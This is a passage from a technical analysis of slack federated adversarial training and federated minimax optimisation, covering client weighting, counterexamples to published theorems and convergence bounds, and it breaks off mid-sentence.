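$$L^\alpha=1.20-\tfrac16(1.04-0.16)=1.053.$$

With K̂ = 2, A is 0.36 and B is 0.84, so L^α is 1.12. The bound has moved closer to L.

This contradicts Theorem 4.1 as Zhu and colleagues print it, which states that L^α decreases in both α and K̂. They prove the claim about α and write that the claim about K̂ follows similarly, but it does not, because raising K̂ by one moves one client's weighted loss a from B to A and changes its multiplier from 1 − α to 1 + α, which adds 2αa to the objective. The claim about α is right except that the inequality should not be strict, since L^α does not change with α when A equals B.

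The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much the slack changes training. In the example, the multipliers for K̂ = 1 average 0.9 across the clients, so most of the drop from 1.20 to 1.053 is rescaling. If clients are equal in size, the rescaling is the same at every θ and does not change the minimisers. Dividing by 0.9 removes it and gives 1.053/0.9 = 1.170, a true weighted average of the client losses.

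Dividing the objective by its average multiplier, W = 1 − α(1 − 2K̂/K), also tightens the guarantee for equal clients. The normalised objective L^α/W lies between (1 − α)L/W and L, so the factor improves from 1/(1 − α) to W/(1 − α). The table gives the values for the five clients at α = 1/6. In the row for K̂ = 0, the objective is the federated adversarial training (FAT) loss multiplied by 5/6.

| K̂ | Average multiplier W | L^α | Normalised | Guarantee factor |
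|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.053 | 1.170 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 1.120 | 1.159 | 1.16 |

The gap between L^α and L is widest at K̂ = 0, where the two have the same minimisers. As K̂ rises, the gap narrows but the guarantee weakens.

The factor of 1.08 cannot be improved. One model might have a loss of 1 on all five clients, and another a loss of 0 on one client and 1.35 on each of the other four. With K̂ = 1, L^α is 0.9 for both, so an exact minimiser may be either one. Their robust objectives are 1 and 1.08, respectively.

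The normalised values in the table fall as K̂ rises, so the printed theorem may be meant for normalised weights. Even with those weights, the theorem isn't true in general. With losses of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the normalised objective rises from 1.48 at K̂ = 1 to 1.52 at K̂ = 2. The objective falls only if the next client to be promoted has a loss below the current weighted average.

### The server's algorithm

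SFAT keeps the rounds of FAT and changes only what happens after local training:

1. Each client sends its average loss on the perturbed examples along with its new parameters.
2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data and sorts the results.
3. The server gives the K̂ clients with the smallest results a relative weight of (1 + α)/(1 − α), gives the others a relative weight of 1, and averages the parameters with these weights and the clients' data sizes.

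At α = 1/6 the relative weight is 1.4. With five equal clients and K̂ = 1, the promoted client's share of the average rises from 20% to 25.9%, and each of the others falls to 18.5%. The exception is batch-normalisation layers, which the server averages as in FedAvg.

The printed formula for step 3 cannot be used as it stands. It defines the weights $P_k$ by dividing by a sum that itself contains the $P_k$:

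$$P_k=\frac{(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)\ \text{ or }\ 1}{\sum_k P_k+2\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If we read the sum on the right as K, the number of clients, the denominator in the example is 5.4 and the five weights add up to 1. But the next line of the algorithm multiplies each $P_k$ by $N_k$ and divides by N. When all clients have the same $N_k$, this divides the weights by five a second time, so the server would shrink every parameter to a fifth of its proper value in every round. The correction term is also right only for K̂ = 1, since each additional promoted client should add another 2α/(1 − α).

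The consistent rule is to weight client k by $P_kN_k/\sum_jP_jN_j$, where $P_k$ is either 1.4 or 1. The released code takes the relative weight as a setting, which is 1.2 in its sample command. The convergence theorem for SFAT divides by the average multiplier, which gives the same rule. Ding, An and colleagues also use normalised weights in the slack objective in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*

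Even with correct weights, the algorithm follows L^α only approximately, because the objective compares all clients at the same θ, whereas each client reports a loss from its own local training. In the earlier client-drift example, two clients have losses θ² and 9(θ − 1)². If each trains to its own optimum and then measures its loss, both report zero, and the server cannot rank them. At the averaged parameters, θ = 0.5, their losses are 0.25 and 2.25. A client can therefore receive extra weight by fitting its own data closely, which also makes it drift from the others.

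Ranking clients by loss causes another problem if some lack the resources for adversarial training and train on unperturbed data instead. Their reported losses would tend to be lower, so a single ranking would favour them even though they do nothing for robustness. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published in the April 2026 issue of IEEE TPAMI, extends the method to such mixtures with a variant, SFAT*, that aggregates the clients hierarchically.

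### Clients of unequal size

When clients differ in size, ranking them by weighted loss can promote a small client despite its high loss. Suppose one client holds 1% of the data and has a loss of 5, while another holds 99% and has a loss of 0.1. Their weighted losses are 0.05 and 0.099, so with K̂ = 1 the server promotes the small client, although its loss is 50 times as high.

L is 0.149 in this case. At α = 1/6, L^α is 0.141, which is below L, as the proof requires. But the multipliers average 0.837, because nearly all the data belong to the client with the lower multiplier. Dividing L^α by that average gives 0.168, so the normalised objective that the server uses is no longer a lower bound on L.

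Ranking by each client's average loss instead would promote the large client. This repairs the normalised objective but breaks the original one:

| Ranking | L^α | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| By weighted loss | 0.141 | 0.168 |
| By average loss | 0.157 | 0.135 |

Shifting weight towards clients with a lower average loss always lowers the weighted average, so ranking clients by average loss guarantees a lower bound if the weights are normalised. If the weights are not normalised, ranking by weighted loss guarantees a lower bound. The two rankings are the same when the clients are equal.

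In their most uneven test, Zhu and colleagues divided SVHN among ten clients that held between 50 and 16,700 images. A client with 50 images would need an average loss 334 times that of the largest client to rank above it, so small clients are almost certain to be promoted whatever their loss. This barely changes the global model, since 1.4 times a tiny share is still tiny, but the small clients take places that would otherwise go to large ones.

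Ding and colleagues rank clients by average loss and normalise, so their version is always a lower bound on the objective they start from. That objective differs from L because it counts every client equally, regardless of size. For the two clients above, it is 2.55, while L is 0.149.

They also propose setting α from the losses, as α = 1 − A/B, where A and B are sums of average losses. This makes the slack very large when K̂ is small. Even if five clients all have the same loss, K̂ = 1 gives A/B = 1/4 and α = 0.75. The promoted client then gets seven times the weight of each other client, or 64% of the total. For the losses from 0.8 to 1.6, α is 0.846 and the promoted client's share is 75%. Zhu and colleagues' fixed values of α keep the weights far closer to those of FAT.

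### A minimum over subsets of clients

The sorting step hides a minimisation. A is the smallest total that any K̂ clients can have, so

$$L^\alpha(\theta)=(1-\alpha)L(\theta)+2\alpha\min_{|S|=\hat K}\ \sum_{k\in S}a_k(\theta),$$

where S ranges over all subsets of K̂ clients. For a fixed S, the right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum of client losses, and it is convex if every client loss is convex. The slack objective takes the lowest of these sums at each θ, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex.

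Two equal clients with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² are enough to show this. The robust objective is L = θ² + 1, which has a single minimum at θ = 0, where both clients have a loss of 1. The smaller of the two losses is θ² + 1 − 2|θ|, so with K̂ = 1,

$$L^\alpha=\theta^2+1-2\alpha|\theta|.$$

The slack objective has two minima, at θ = α and θ = −α. The best model, θ = 0, is now a local maximum. At either minimum the robust objective is 1 + α², so the excess is α². At α = 1/6 the excess is 0.028, well below the guaranteed bound of 1.2.

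The excess is small, but it leaves one client worse off. At θ = 1/6 the first client's loss drops from 1 to 0.69 and the second's rises from 1 to 1.36. Because the problem is symmetric, which client benefits depends only on the starting point. Once θ is slightly positive, the first client has the lower loss and gets more weight, which increases θ further.

More generally, every local minimum of the slack objective L^α is also a local minimum of some fixed weighting of the clients. Suppose θ is a local minimum of L^α, and let S be a subset that attains the minimum there. The weighted sum for S equals L^α at θ and is at least L^α everywhere else, so θ is also a local minimum of that weighted sum. There are five such weightings with five clients and K̂ = 1, and about ten billion with 50 clients and K̂ = 10, the ratio that Zhu and colleagues use.

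If training settled near one of these minima, we would expect the same clients to stay promoted, barring ties and noise. Zhu and colleagues tracked which client was promoted during a CIFAR-10 run with five clients. The promoted client kept changing, and all five were promoted about equally often. The run may therefore have behaved more like FAT with weights that vary from round to round than like a descent to a minimum of L^α.

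Neural network losses are already non-convex, so losing convexity matters little in practice. It matters more for the theory, because the federated convergence theorem for SFAT assumes strongly convex losses, and the losses in the two-client example satisfy that assumption.

### The opposite choice: Agnostic Federated Learning

Agnostic Federated Learning (AFL), which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019, reweights clients in the other direction. It addresses ordinary federated training where the data that the model will face may not match the mixture of clients in training. AFL therefore minimises the loss under the worst mixture:

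$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_kL_k(\theta),$$

where Λ is a set of allowed weights, each non-negative and summing to 1. If Λ contains all such weights, the inner maximum is the highest client loss. If Λ contains the clients' true data shares, the AFL objective is at least L, which makes it an upper-bound surrogate.

A maximum of convex functions is convex, so AFL preserves the convexity that the slack objective can lose. For the two clients above, the AFL objective with all weights allowed is (1 + |θ|)². Its only minimum is at θ = 0, the same as for the robust objective.

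Zhu and colleagues argue against emphasising high-loss clients in adversarial training. They write that AFL performs worse than FAT, but the experiment they cite tests a variant of their own, Re-SFAT, which gives the lowest-loss client less weight than the others. Re-SFAT reweights clients much less strongly than AFL can. With five equal clients and a relative weight of 0.8 for the lowest-loss client, Re-SFAT gives each of the others 20.8% of the total weight, whereas AFL can put all the weight on one client.

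Reversing the slack also restores convexity. The reversed objective is L + α(B − A), the maximum over all choices of K̂ clients of a weighted sum in which those clients' losses are multiplied by 1 − α and the rest by 1 + α. In the two-client example this is θ² + 1 + 2α|θ|, whose only minimum is at the best model. Yet in the paper's tests Re-SFAT was less accurate than FAT, and SFAT was more accurate. If the slack helps, it would have to be through how the parameters move during training or how the trained model behaves on new data, because minimising a reweighted objective cannot give a lower L than minimising L itself.

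### Who bears the cost

At a fixed average, the slack objective is lower when the clients' losses are unequal. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on each of five equal clients, and another has losses of 0.5, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2. The robust objective is lower for the first model (1 against 1.02), and so is the AFL objective (1 against 1.2). With K̂ = 1 and α = 1/6, the slack objective is lower for the second (0.883 against 0.9), although that model has a higher loss on four of the five clients.

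Down-weighting most affects clients with persistently high losses. SFAT treats a high loss as a sign that the local attack has biased the model, but a client may also have a high loss because its photographs are dark, its labels are noisy, or it holds classes that few others have. The server receives only one number per client, so it cannot tell these cases apart. Down-weighting a client with noisy labels may help the others, but if a client is the only one with a rare class, down-weighting it removes information that the global model cannot get elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues accept that a smaller loss does not always mean a smaller bias.

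Their per-client results show little sign of such harm. On SVHN, accuracy under attack on held-out data rose for all five clients, by 0.05 to 1.51 points, and the client with the lowest accuracy gained the most. On CIFAR-10, where they measured accuracy on the training data, the client that was already most accurate gained 2.9 points and the second least accurate gained 0.6. It probably helps that the promoted client changes between rounds, so a client that loses weight in one round gains it in another. But these clients were about equal in size, and each held a different group of classes by design. The promoted client is less likely to change if one client's data are harder than the others' throughout training.

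The rule also rewards a client for reporting a low loss. A client can lower its reported loss by running a weaker attack, which saves computation, or by sending a false number, and the server cannot check either without seeing the data. At α = 1/6, a promoted client gets only 1.4 times the weight of one that isn't promoted. With the α that Ding and colleagues' formula gives for five equal losses, it would get seven times the weight.

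## Convergence when the objective is split across clients

SFAT reweights the clients once per round, but each client takes many training steps between reweightings. Those steps affect whether the averaged model approaches a minimum of either the slack objective or the robust objective. In a min-max problem, both the parameters and the perturbations can drift during these steps.

### Local descent-ascent

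*Stochastic gradient descent-ascent* (SGDA) keeps one set of parameters θ and one perturbation δ. Each step moves θ down the gradient of the loss and δ up it. Deng and Mahdavi (2021), in *Local Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, adapted it to federated training. Client i has a loss $f_i(\theta,\delta)$, and the n clients together solve

$$\min_\theta\max_\delta F(\theta,\delta),\qquad F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i .$$

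Every client takes τ steps on its own copies of θ and δ, and the server then averages both. With τ = 1 this is the same as SGDA on F. With more steps the copies separate, and their average may not be where SGDA would have gone. Take two clients with

$$f_1=\tfrac12\theta^2+\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2,\qquad f_2=\tfrac32(\theta-2)^2+\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2 .$$

Client 1 alone would settle at θ = δ = 0, the *saddle point* of its loss, where changing θ alone cannot lower the loss and changing δ alone cannot raise it. Client 2 alone would settle at θ = δ = 1.5. Averaging these solutions gives θ = δ = 0.75, but the saddle point of F is at θ = δ = 1. If both clients train to convergence in every round, the model stays at 0.75, where the maximum of F over δ is 1.59, compared with 1.50 at the saddle point.

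Existing bounds on client drift did not cover this case, because errors in θ and δ affect each other. For clients with identically distributed data, the drift bound of Deng and Mahdavi contains the factor $(1+(M-\mu)\eta)^{2\tau}$, where η is the step size, τ is the number of local steps, M limits how fast the gradient changes, and μ is the minimum curvature in each variable. With M − μ = 9 and η = 0.01, the factor is 5.6 for ten local steps and about 30 million for a hundred, so longer local training needs smaller steps.

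### Rates and what they assume

The basic theorems assume that each client's gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, and that a gradient computed on a random batch equals the client's true gradient on average, with variance at most σ². Most also assume a limit on how much the clients differ. Let ς² be the largest value, over all θ and δ, of the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the mean gradient.

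The best guarantee is for losses that are strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ. After T steps per client, the squared distance to the saddle point shrinks in proportion to 1/(nT), the same rate as one client training for nT steps. Differences between clients affect this guarantee only through their gradients at the saddle point, which in the example are 2 and −2 in θ. When clients have different data, Deng and Mahdavi's analysis requires on the order of √(nT) communication rounds. For 100 clients and a million steps each, that is 10,000 rounds of 100 steps.

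Neural networks are not convex in θ, so the remaining results concern the gradient of Φ(θ) = max_δ F(θ, δ). They differ in what they assume about the inner maximisation:

- Strong concavity gives a single peak with curvature of at least μ. The weaker *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, ½‖∇_δF‖² ≥ μ(max F − F), allows other shapes but requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far below its maximum.
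- Plain concavity allows flat peaks. The maximiser can then jump as θ changes, which puts kinks in Φ.
- *One-point concavity* requires the inequality that defines concavity only between each point and a maximiser, so the gradient always leans towards that maximiser.

When Φ is not differentiable everywhere, the theorems use its *Moreau envelope*, the minimum over θ′ of Φ(θ′) + M‖θ′ − θ‖². A small gradient of this smoothed function means that θ is close to a nearly stationary point of Φ. For the harder problems, Deng and Mahdavi also compute the ascent gradient at an old copy of θ, which they refresh only occasionally, so the function that δ ascends stays fixed between refreshes.

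*Federated Minimax Optimization* (Sharma, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tightened the analysis, and *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity* (Sharma, Panda and Joshi, 2023) reduced the communication further. Each cell of the table shows how the number of gradient computations per client, then the number of communication rounds, grows with the target gradient length ε as ε shrinks, leaving out constants and the dependence on curvature.

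| Inner problem | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | 1/(nε⁶), 1/(n^(1/3)ε⁴) | 1/(nε⁴), 1/ε³ | 1/(nε⁴), 1/ε² |
| Concave | no result | 1/(nε⁸), 1/ε⁷ | 1/(nε⁸), 1/ε⁴ |
| One-point concave | 1/ε¹², n^(1/6)/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁸, 1/ε⁷ | 1/(nε⁸), 1/ε⁴ |

For a strongly concave inner problem, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000 in the 2021 analysis, 1,000 in the 2022 one and 100 in the 2023 one. The 2022 and 2023 figures also hold under the PL condition.

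The 2022 theorem separates the cost of local steps from everything else. With κ = M/μ, ascent step size η, and Δ for how far Φ starts above its minimum, Sharma and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb E\|\nabla\Phi\|^2\;\lesssim\;\kappa^2\Big[\frac{\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{n}\Big]+\kappa^2(\tau-1)^2\eta^2(\sigma^2+\varsigma^2).$$

The bracket is the error that would remain if the server averaged after every step. The last term is the error added by drift, which is zero at τ = 1 and grows with the square of the number of extra local steps. Halving η halves the sampling noise in the bracket but cuts the drift term to a quarter, so in a long enough run with small steps, drift no longer affects the leading rate. The method in the 2023 paper needs fewer rounds because the server has its own learning rate. The clients can then take small steps, which limit drift, while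 the server takes a large step along their average.

### Unequal local work changes the objective

The 2023 paper also covers clients that take different numbers of steps. Suppose client i has weight $p_i$ in the objective and takes $\tau_i$ small steps. Plain averaging then follows a different objective, with weights

$$w_i=\frac{p_i\tau_i}{\sum_j p_j\tau_j}.$$

If the two clients in the example take two and five steps, their weights are 2/7 and 5/7 instead of 1/2 each, and θ settles near 1.25 instead of 1. Sharma and colleagues correct this by dividing each client's update by the number of steps it took before averaging.

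This matters for FAT because clients with more data take more steps in a fixed number of local epochs. The uneven SVHN split described earlier has 50 to 16,700 images per client. With batches of 128, the size Zhu and colleagues use, the smallest client takes 1 step per epoch and the largest takes 131. Averaging by data size gives the largest client 334 times the weight of the smallest, and the extra steps raise that ratio to about 44,000. The slack multiplies a promoted client's weight by 1.2 in Zhu and colleagues' SVHN experiments, so in this split unequal local work changes the objective far more than the slack does.

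### One perturbation for everyone or one per example

In local SGDA the clients share δ. When Deng and Mahdavi test robust neural network training, they add the same δ to every image on every client:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|\le1}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Sharma and colleagues use the same form in their 2022 experiments. FAT instead chooses a separate perturbation for each image. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, so the objective with a shared perturbation is a lower-bound surrogate for the robust objective, and the gap between the two can be large.

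Suppose two clients have three images each, and δ ranges from −1 to 1. On client A, the loss is 1 + δ for two images and 1 − δ for the third. On client B, it is 1 − δ for two and 1 + δ for the third. If all the images share one δ, the increases and decreases cancel, and the average loss is always 1. If each client has its own δ, each client's average loss can reach 1.33. If each image has its own δ, every loss can reach 2. A theorem about the shared form therefore applies to an objective that equals 1 in this example, while the robust objective equals 2.

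One could stack all the perturbations into a single vector, which for the CIFAR-10 training images would have about 154 million coordinates. This fits the formula but makes the convergence rates much worse. Each client's loss depends only on its own block of the vector, and the other clients return that block unchanged, so with five clients, averaging keeps only a fifth of the progress on it. If $g_i$ is the ascent gradient on client i's block, the measure of client differences in δ becomes (1 − 1/n) times the average of ‖g_i‖², even if all clients hold the same kind of data. The PL constant also falls from μ to μ/n. The number of gradients in the 2022 bound grows as κ⁴/n, so with this smaller constant it would rise as n³ instead of falling as 1/n.

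FAT avoids the problem by never averaging perturbations. Each client computes new ones with PGD for every batch and then discards them, so only the parameters drift.

### Keeping the perturbation on the client

*Robust Federated Learning* (Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary choose one affine transformation per client, $x\mapsto\Lambda_i x+b_i$, which it applies to all of client i's images. This could represent a scanner that slightly darkens every image from one hospital. The clients send only the model parameters to the server. The convergence results require the PL condition in the maximisation variable. An affine map shared by all of a client's images also can't reproduce perturbations chosen separately for each image.

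Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, allow more general private variables. In a *Stackelberg* game a leader commits first and the followers respond as well as they can. Here the leader is the shared model, and each client has a follower $\delta_i$ confined to a set $\mathcal Y_i$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal Y_i} f_i(\theta,\delta_i).$$

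If $\delta_i$ contains one perturbation per image, this is the robust objective, except for how it weights clients of different sizes. When the losses are concave in $\delta_i$, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ gradients and 1/ε⁴ rounds. These are the same powers of ε as in the 2023 result for a shared variable, so keeping the perturbations private and projecting them onto their sets does not worsen the rate.

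Under a version of the PL condition for constrained sets, their bound contains an error proportional to the variance of the ascent gradient, and no choice of step size removes it. They attribute this error to the private variables, which the server never receives and so cannot average to reduce the noise. That explanation is doubtful because a single client has nothing to average either, yet for one unconstrained client the 2022 bound has a noise term that shrinks with the step size. The persistent error may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The error does level off in their synthetic test, but an error proportional to the step size would also level off, and they compare two noise levels rather than two step sizes.

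To remove the floor, each client stores a snapshot of its variables at every communication round and corrects each ascent gradient with the gradient at the snapshot on the same sample, which cancels most of the noise. The corrected method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradients and 1/ε³ rounds. The correction helps FAT little, since the gradient of one image's loss with respect to that image involves no sampling. The noise matters when many examples share a variable, as in the language experiment, where each client trains one small network to generate perturbations for all its texts. Giving each client its own generator, instead of sharing one across clients, raised the worst client's accuracy on unperturbed text from 34.1% to 38.2% but lowered the average from 55.6% to 54.5%.

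Their theorems also require every client to take part in every round. A client that misses rounds returns with perturbations fitted to an old model. FAT avoids this problem too, because it starts each attack from scratch.

### Training without a server

*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) studies the setting closest to FAT in its treatment of perturbations, but connects the participants in a graph instead of through a server. Each participant perturbs every example in its batch, takes one gradient step and averages its parameters with its neighbours'. The participants' parameters differ because information takes several steps to cross the graph, not because of long local training.

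The convergence results do not require the loss to be concave in the perturbation, and they allow the worst-case loss to be non-differentiable at some points. For strongly convex losses, the clients approach the best robust model at a geometric rate, to within a distance on the order of η + ε, where ε here is the largest perturbation radius in the network. The ε term arises because the attack may miss the maximum, and it disappears if the attack is exact. For non-convex losses, the corresponding error, measured by stationarity, is on the order of η + ε².

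These bounds hold even when the attack is weak. Any two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so if the parameter gradient changes smoothly with the input, every point in the ball, including the unperturbed input, gives a gradient within a multiple of ε of the correct one. An error term of this order is therefore too coarse to separate adversarial training from ordinary training on the same data. The term also may not be small for images, since a perturbation with 3,072 coordinates and a limit of 8/255 on each can have a Euclidean length of 1.74.

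### Assumptions that deep networks break

The PL condition is the most doubtful assumption in this literature. Sharma and colleagues support it by citing work showing that it holds in networks with very many parameters, where the training loss is treated as a function of those parameters. That work may justify the assumption when the maximising player is itself a network, but it doesn't show that the loss satisfies the condition as a function of the input image.

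Model F, the one-dimensional example on which FGSM failed, violates this condition. Its loss is 2 + 1.5 sin(πδ) for δ between −1 and 1. Ascent from any point left of −0.5 moves to −1, where the gradient points out of the interval and the projection holds the perturbation in place. The loss there is 2, but the maximum is 3.5. The usual form of the condition does not rule out this point, because the raw gradient there is large. Yashwanth and colleagues therefore measure the movement that remains after projection. At −1 that movement is zero although the loss is below its maximum, so model F violates their version too. Concavity and one-point concavity fail for the same reason.

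ReLU networks also lack a gradient that changes smoothly. For the worst-case loss, smoothness is a problem even without ReLUs. Logistic regression with weights w has a smooth loss, but under perturbations of up to ε per coordinate the worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big),\qquad y=\pm1,$$

which has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero.

A uniform bound on client differences can fail even for very simple losses. In the descent-ascent example, the two clients' θ-gradients differ by 2θ − 6, which is unbounded in θ, so ς² is infinite. A bound over the region that training visits would be enough, but it would require a proof that training stays in that region.

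Finally, gradient noise may have no bounded variance. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, cite several studies that found heavy-tailed gradients in deep networks, where a single extreme batch can dominate an update. They assume only that the noise has a bounded moment of order s, for some s between 1 and 2, with s = 2 being the usual variance assumption. Their clients divide each update direction by its length, so that an extreme gradient can't cause an extreme step, and correct for the difference between local and global gradients. They need no limit on client differences. After T rounds of p local steps on N clients, the expected gradient length shrinks in proportion to

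$$(TNp)^{-(s-1)/(2s)}.$$

At s = 2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. This factor rises to 64 at s = 1.5 and 4,096 at s = 1.2. A second version of the method uses Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, and has the same rate. Both versions still need a shared perturbation variable and the PL condition.

### SFAT's centralised bound

Zhu and colleagues give two convergence theorems for SFAT. Theorem 4.2 treats the slack objective $L^\alpha$ as if one machine were minimising it. Let C be the bound that Sinha and colleagues proved for centralised training with a distance penalty and a strongly concave inner problem. The theorem states that

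$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla L^\alpha(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\Big(1+\alpha\,\frac{\bar\xi}{N}\Big)\,C,$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the number of examples on promoted clients minus the number on all the others, averaged over training. With five equal clients, one of them promoted, and α = 1/6, the factor is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.9. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a larger α brings faster convergence.

The factor 0.9 is simply the average multiplier W of the slack objective. Multiplying any loss by 0.9 multiplies its squared gradient by 0.81, without bringing the model closer to a minimum. At α = 0.9 the factor is 0.46, so the theorem promises the most when training almost ignores four of the five clients. For the normalised weights $w_k$ that SFAT's server uses, and client gradients $g_k$, the proof's own argument gives

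$$\Big\|\sum_k w_kg_k\Big\|^2\;\le\;\sum_k w_k\|g_k\|^2\;\le\;C,$$

and the supposed speed-up is gone.

The theorem's version of this step is wrong when W is above 1. For example, if the promoted clients hold 80% of the data and α = 1/6, then W = 1.1. When all clients have the same gradient g, the left side is 1.21‖g‖², which exceeds the proof's bound of 1.1‖g‖².

A deeper problem is that the proof bounds every client's average squared gradient by C at the parameters of one shared model, but derives this bound for a model that trains on client k alone. The earlier two-client example, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², shows that the bound cannot hold for the shared model. The gradients are 2(θ − 1) and 2(θ + 1), so their average squared length is 4θ² + 4, which is never below 4, whereas C tends to zero as training continues if the inner problem is solved exactly. At θ = 1/6, a minimum of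 the slack objective for α = 1/6, the client gradients are −5/3 and 7/3, which cancel in the weighted sum although neither is zero.

So the proof fails, but a correct centralised result is available by another route. Let $L_S$ be the slack-weighted sum when S is the set of promoted clients. The slack objective is the minimum of these sums over S. Assume that the gradient of each sum changes by at most M per unit of distance, and let S be the set that attains the minimum at θ. For any other θ′,

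$$L^\alpha(\theta')\le L_S(\theta')\le L^\alpha(\theta)+\nabla L_S(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)+\frac M2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

A gradient step of size 1/M therefore lowers $L^\alpha$ by at least ‖∇L_S(θ)‖²/(2M), even if the ranking changes along the way. Adding up T such steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L_{S_t}(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2M\,\big(L^\alpha(\theta^0)-\inf L^\alpha\big)}{T}.$$

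This is the usual rate for gradient descent on a smooth non-convex function. The kinks where the ranking switches don't worsen it, because a minimum of smooth functions can only bend downwards at a kink. The argument requires the server to rank the clients at the current θ, and it shows no advantage over minimising the robust objective R directly.

It also says nothing yet about R. Since $L^\alpha=(1-\alpha)R+2\alpha A$, where A is the promoted clients' part of R, a stationary point of the slack objective away from ties satisfies

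$$\nabla R=-\frac{2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\nabla A .$$

At α = 1/6, the gradient of R is 0.4 times as long as that of A. In the two-client example, it is 1/3 at θ = 1/6. With five equal clients, one of them promoted, and no client's gradient longer than G, the remaining gradient of R is at most 0.08G. This remainder vanishes as α goes to zero, but longer training does not remove it.

### SFAT's federated bound

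Theorem 4.3 covers several local steps. It takes over a rate that Li, Huang and colleagues (2019) proved for FedAvg in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*. With normalised weights $w_k$, client losses that are λ-strongly convex in the parameters with gradients that change by at most M per unit of distance, and κ = M/λ, the theorem states that after T steps the excess of the SFAT loss over its minimum is at most

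$$\frac{\kappa}{\gamma+T-1}\Big(\frac{2B}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\gamma}2\,\mathbb E\|\theta^0-\theta^*\|^2\Big),\quad B=\sum_kw_k^2\sigma_k^2+6M\Gamma+8(E-1)^2G^2 .$$

Here E is the number of local steps per round, γ is the larger of 8κ and E, $\sigma_k^2$ bounds the gradient noise on client k, and G² bounds the expected squared gradient. Γ is the lowest weighted loss a shared model can reach minus the weighted average of the lowest losses the clients could reach separately.

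Zhu and colleagues themselves call the convergence "indefinite compared to the standard FAT", and the three parts of B show why. For clients of equal size and noise, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal. Promoting one of five such clients at α = 1/6 raises it from 0.200 to 0.204. Γ can fall, as it does from 1 to 0.972 in the two-client example. But Γ would also fall to zero if one client had all the weight, so a smaller Γ can mean only that the model is no longer being trained to fit every client.

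The last part, which comes from local drift, is very large and is the same for FAT and SFAT. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, five clients hold 10,000 images each and train for ten epochs per round in batches of 32, so each client takes 3,130 local steps per round. The drift part is then about 78 million times G². The noise part is at most 0.21G², and under the theorem's assumptions the part with Γ is at most 3κG². Unless κ is in the tens of millions, any difference between the two methods is negligible compared with the drift part.

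The bound is also uninformative at this number of local steps. The theorem describes T as the number of rounds, but the proof counts local steps, so 100 rounds give T = 313,000. This makes the bound at least about 500G²/λ. Wherever the gradient norm is at most G, strong convexity alone limits the excess loss to G²/(2λ), which is about a thousand times smaller.

The theorem also treats the weights as fixed. B contains only the last round's weights, and the proof measures the distance to a single optimum θ*, but the optimum changes when the ranking changes. In the two-client example, it is at 1/6 when one client is promoted and at −1/6 when the other is. If noise alternates which client is promoted and the steps are small, the updates cancel and θ stays near 0, where the slack objective is 1 instead of its minimum, 0.972. This would contradict the theorem but benefit the user, because θ = 0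 minimizes the robust objective.

Even if the ranking never changes, the theorem proves convergence only to the optimum of a reweighted objective. In the example, R at that optimum exceeds its minimum by α². The assumptions also exclude most adversarial training, since neural network losses are not convex in θ and the worst-case loss is not smooth even for logistic regression.

Convergence is easier to analyse when the client weights come from a maximisation, as in Agnostic Federated Learning. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, give more weight to clients with high losses and reduce the influence of suspicious examples within each client. The server updates the client weights in small gradient steps. Their convergence analysis assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters. Maximising over the weights preserves this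 convexity, but the slack objective can lose it.

SFAT*, the journal version's variant for mixtures of adversarial and ordinary training, doesn't remove these difficulties. A proof still has to handle the switches as long as the weights depend on loss rankings, and for SFAT* it must also handle clients that minimise different kinds of loss.

### What a sufficient theorem would need

A theorem that supports SFAT for neural networks would have to assume one perturbation per example and an attack that may stop at a poor local maximum. PGD training doesn't exactly follow the gradient of any fixed function, because the update leaves out how the attack's endpoint changes with θ. The theorem therefore needs an explicit error term for the attack that is smaller than the error from using the unperturbed input.

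The ranking should use the losses of the averaged model, not those from local training. A client could run the attack on the model it receives, before its first local step, and report the resulting loss. This would take one extra pass over the data per round and would make the promoted set match the slack objective. The descent argument above would then cover one exact gradient step per round. For many local steps, the proof would also need a drift term like the one in the 2022 bound and a correction for clients that do unequal amounts of work.

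To reach the robust objective, the theorem could combine its bound on ∇L^α with

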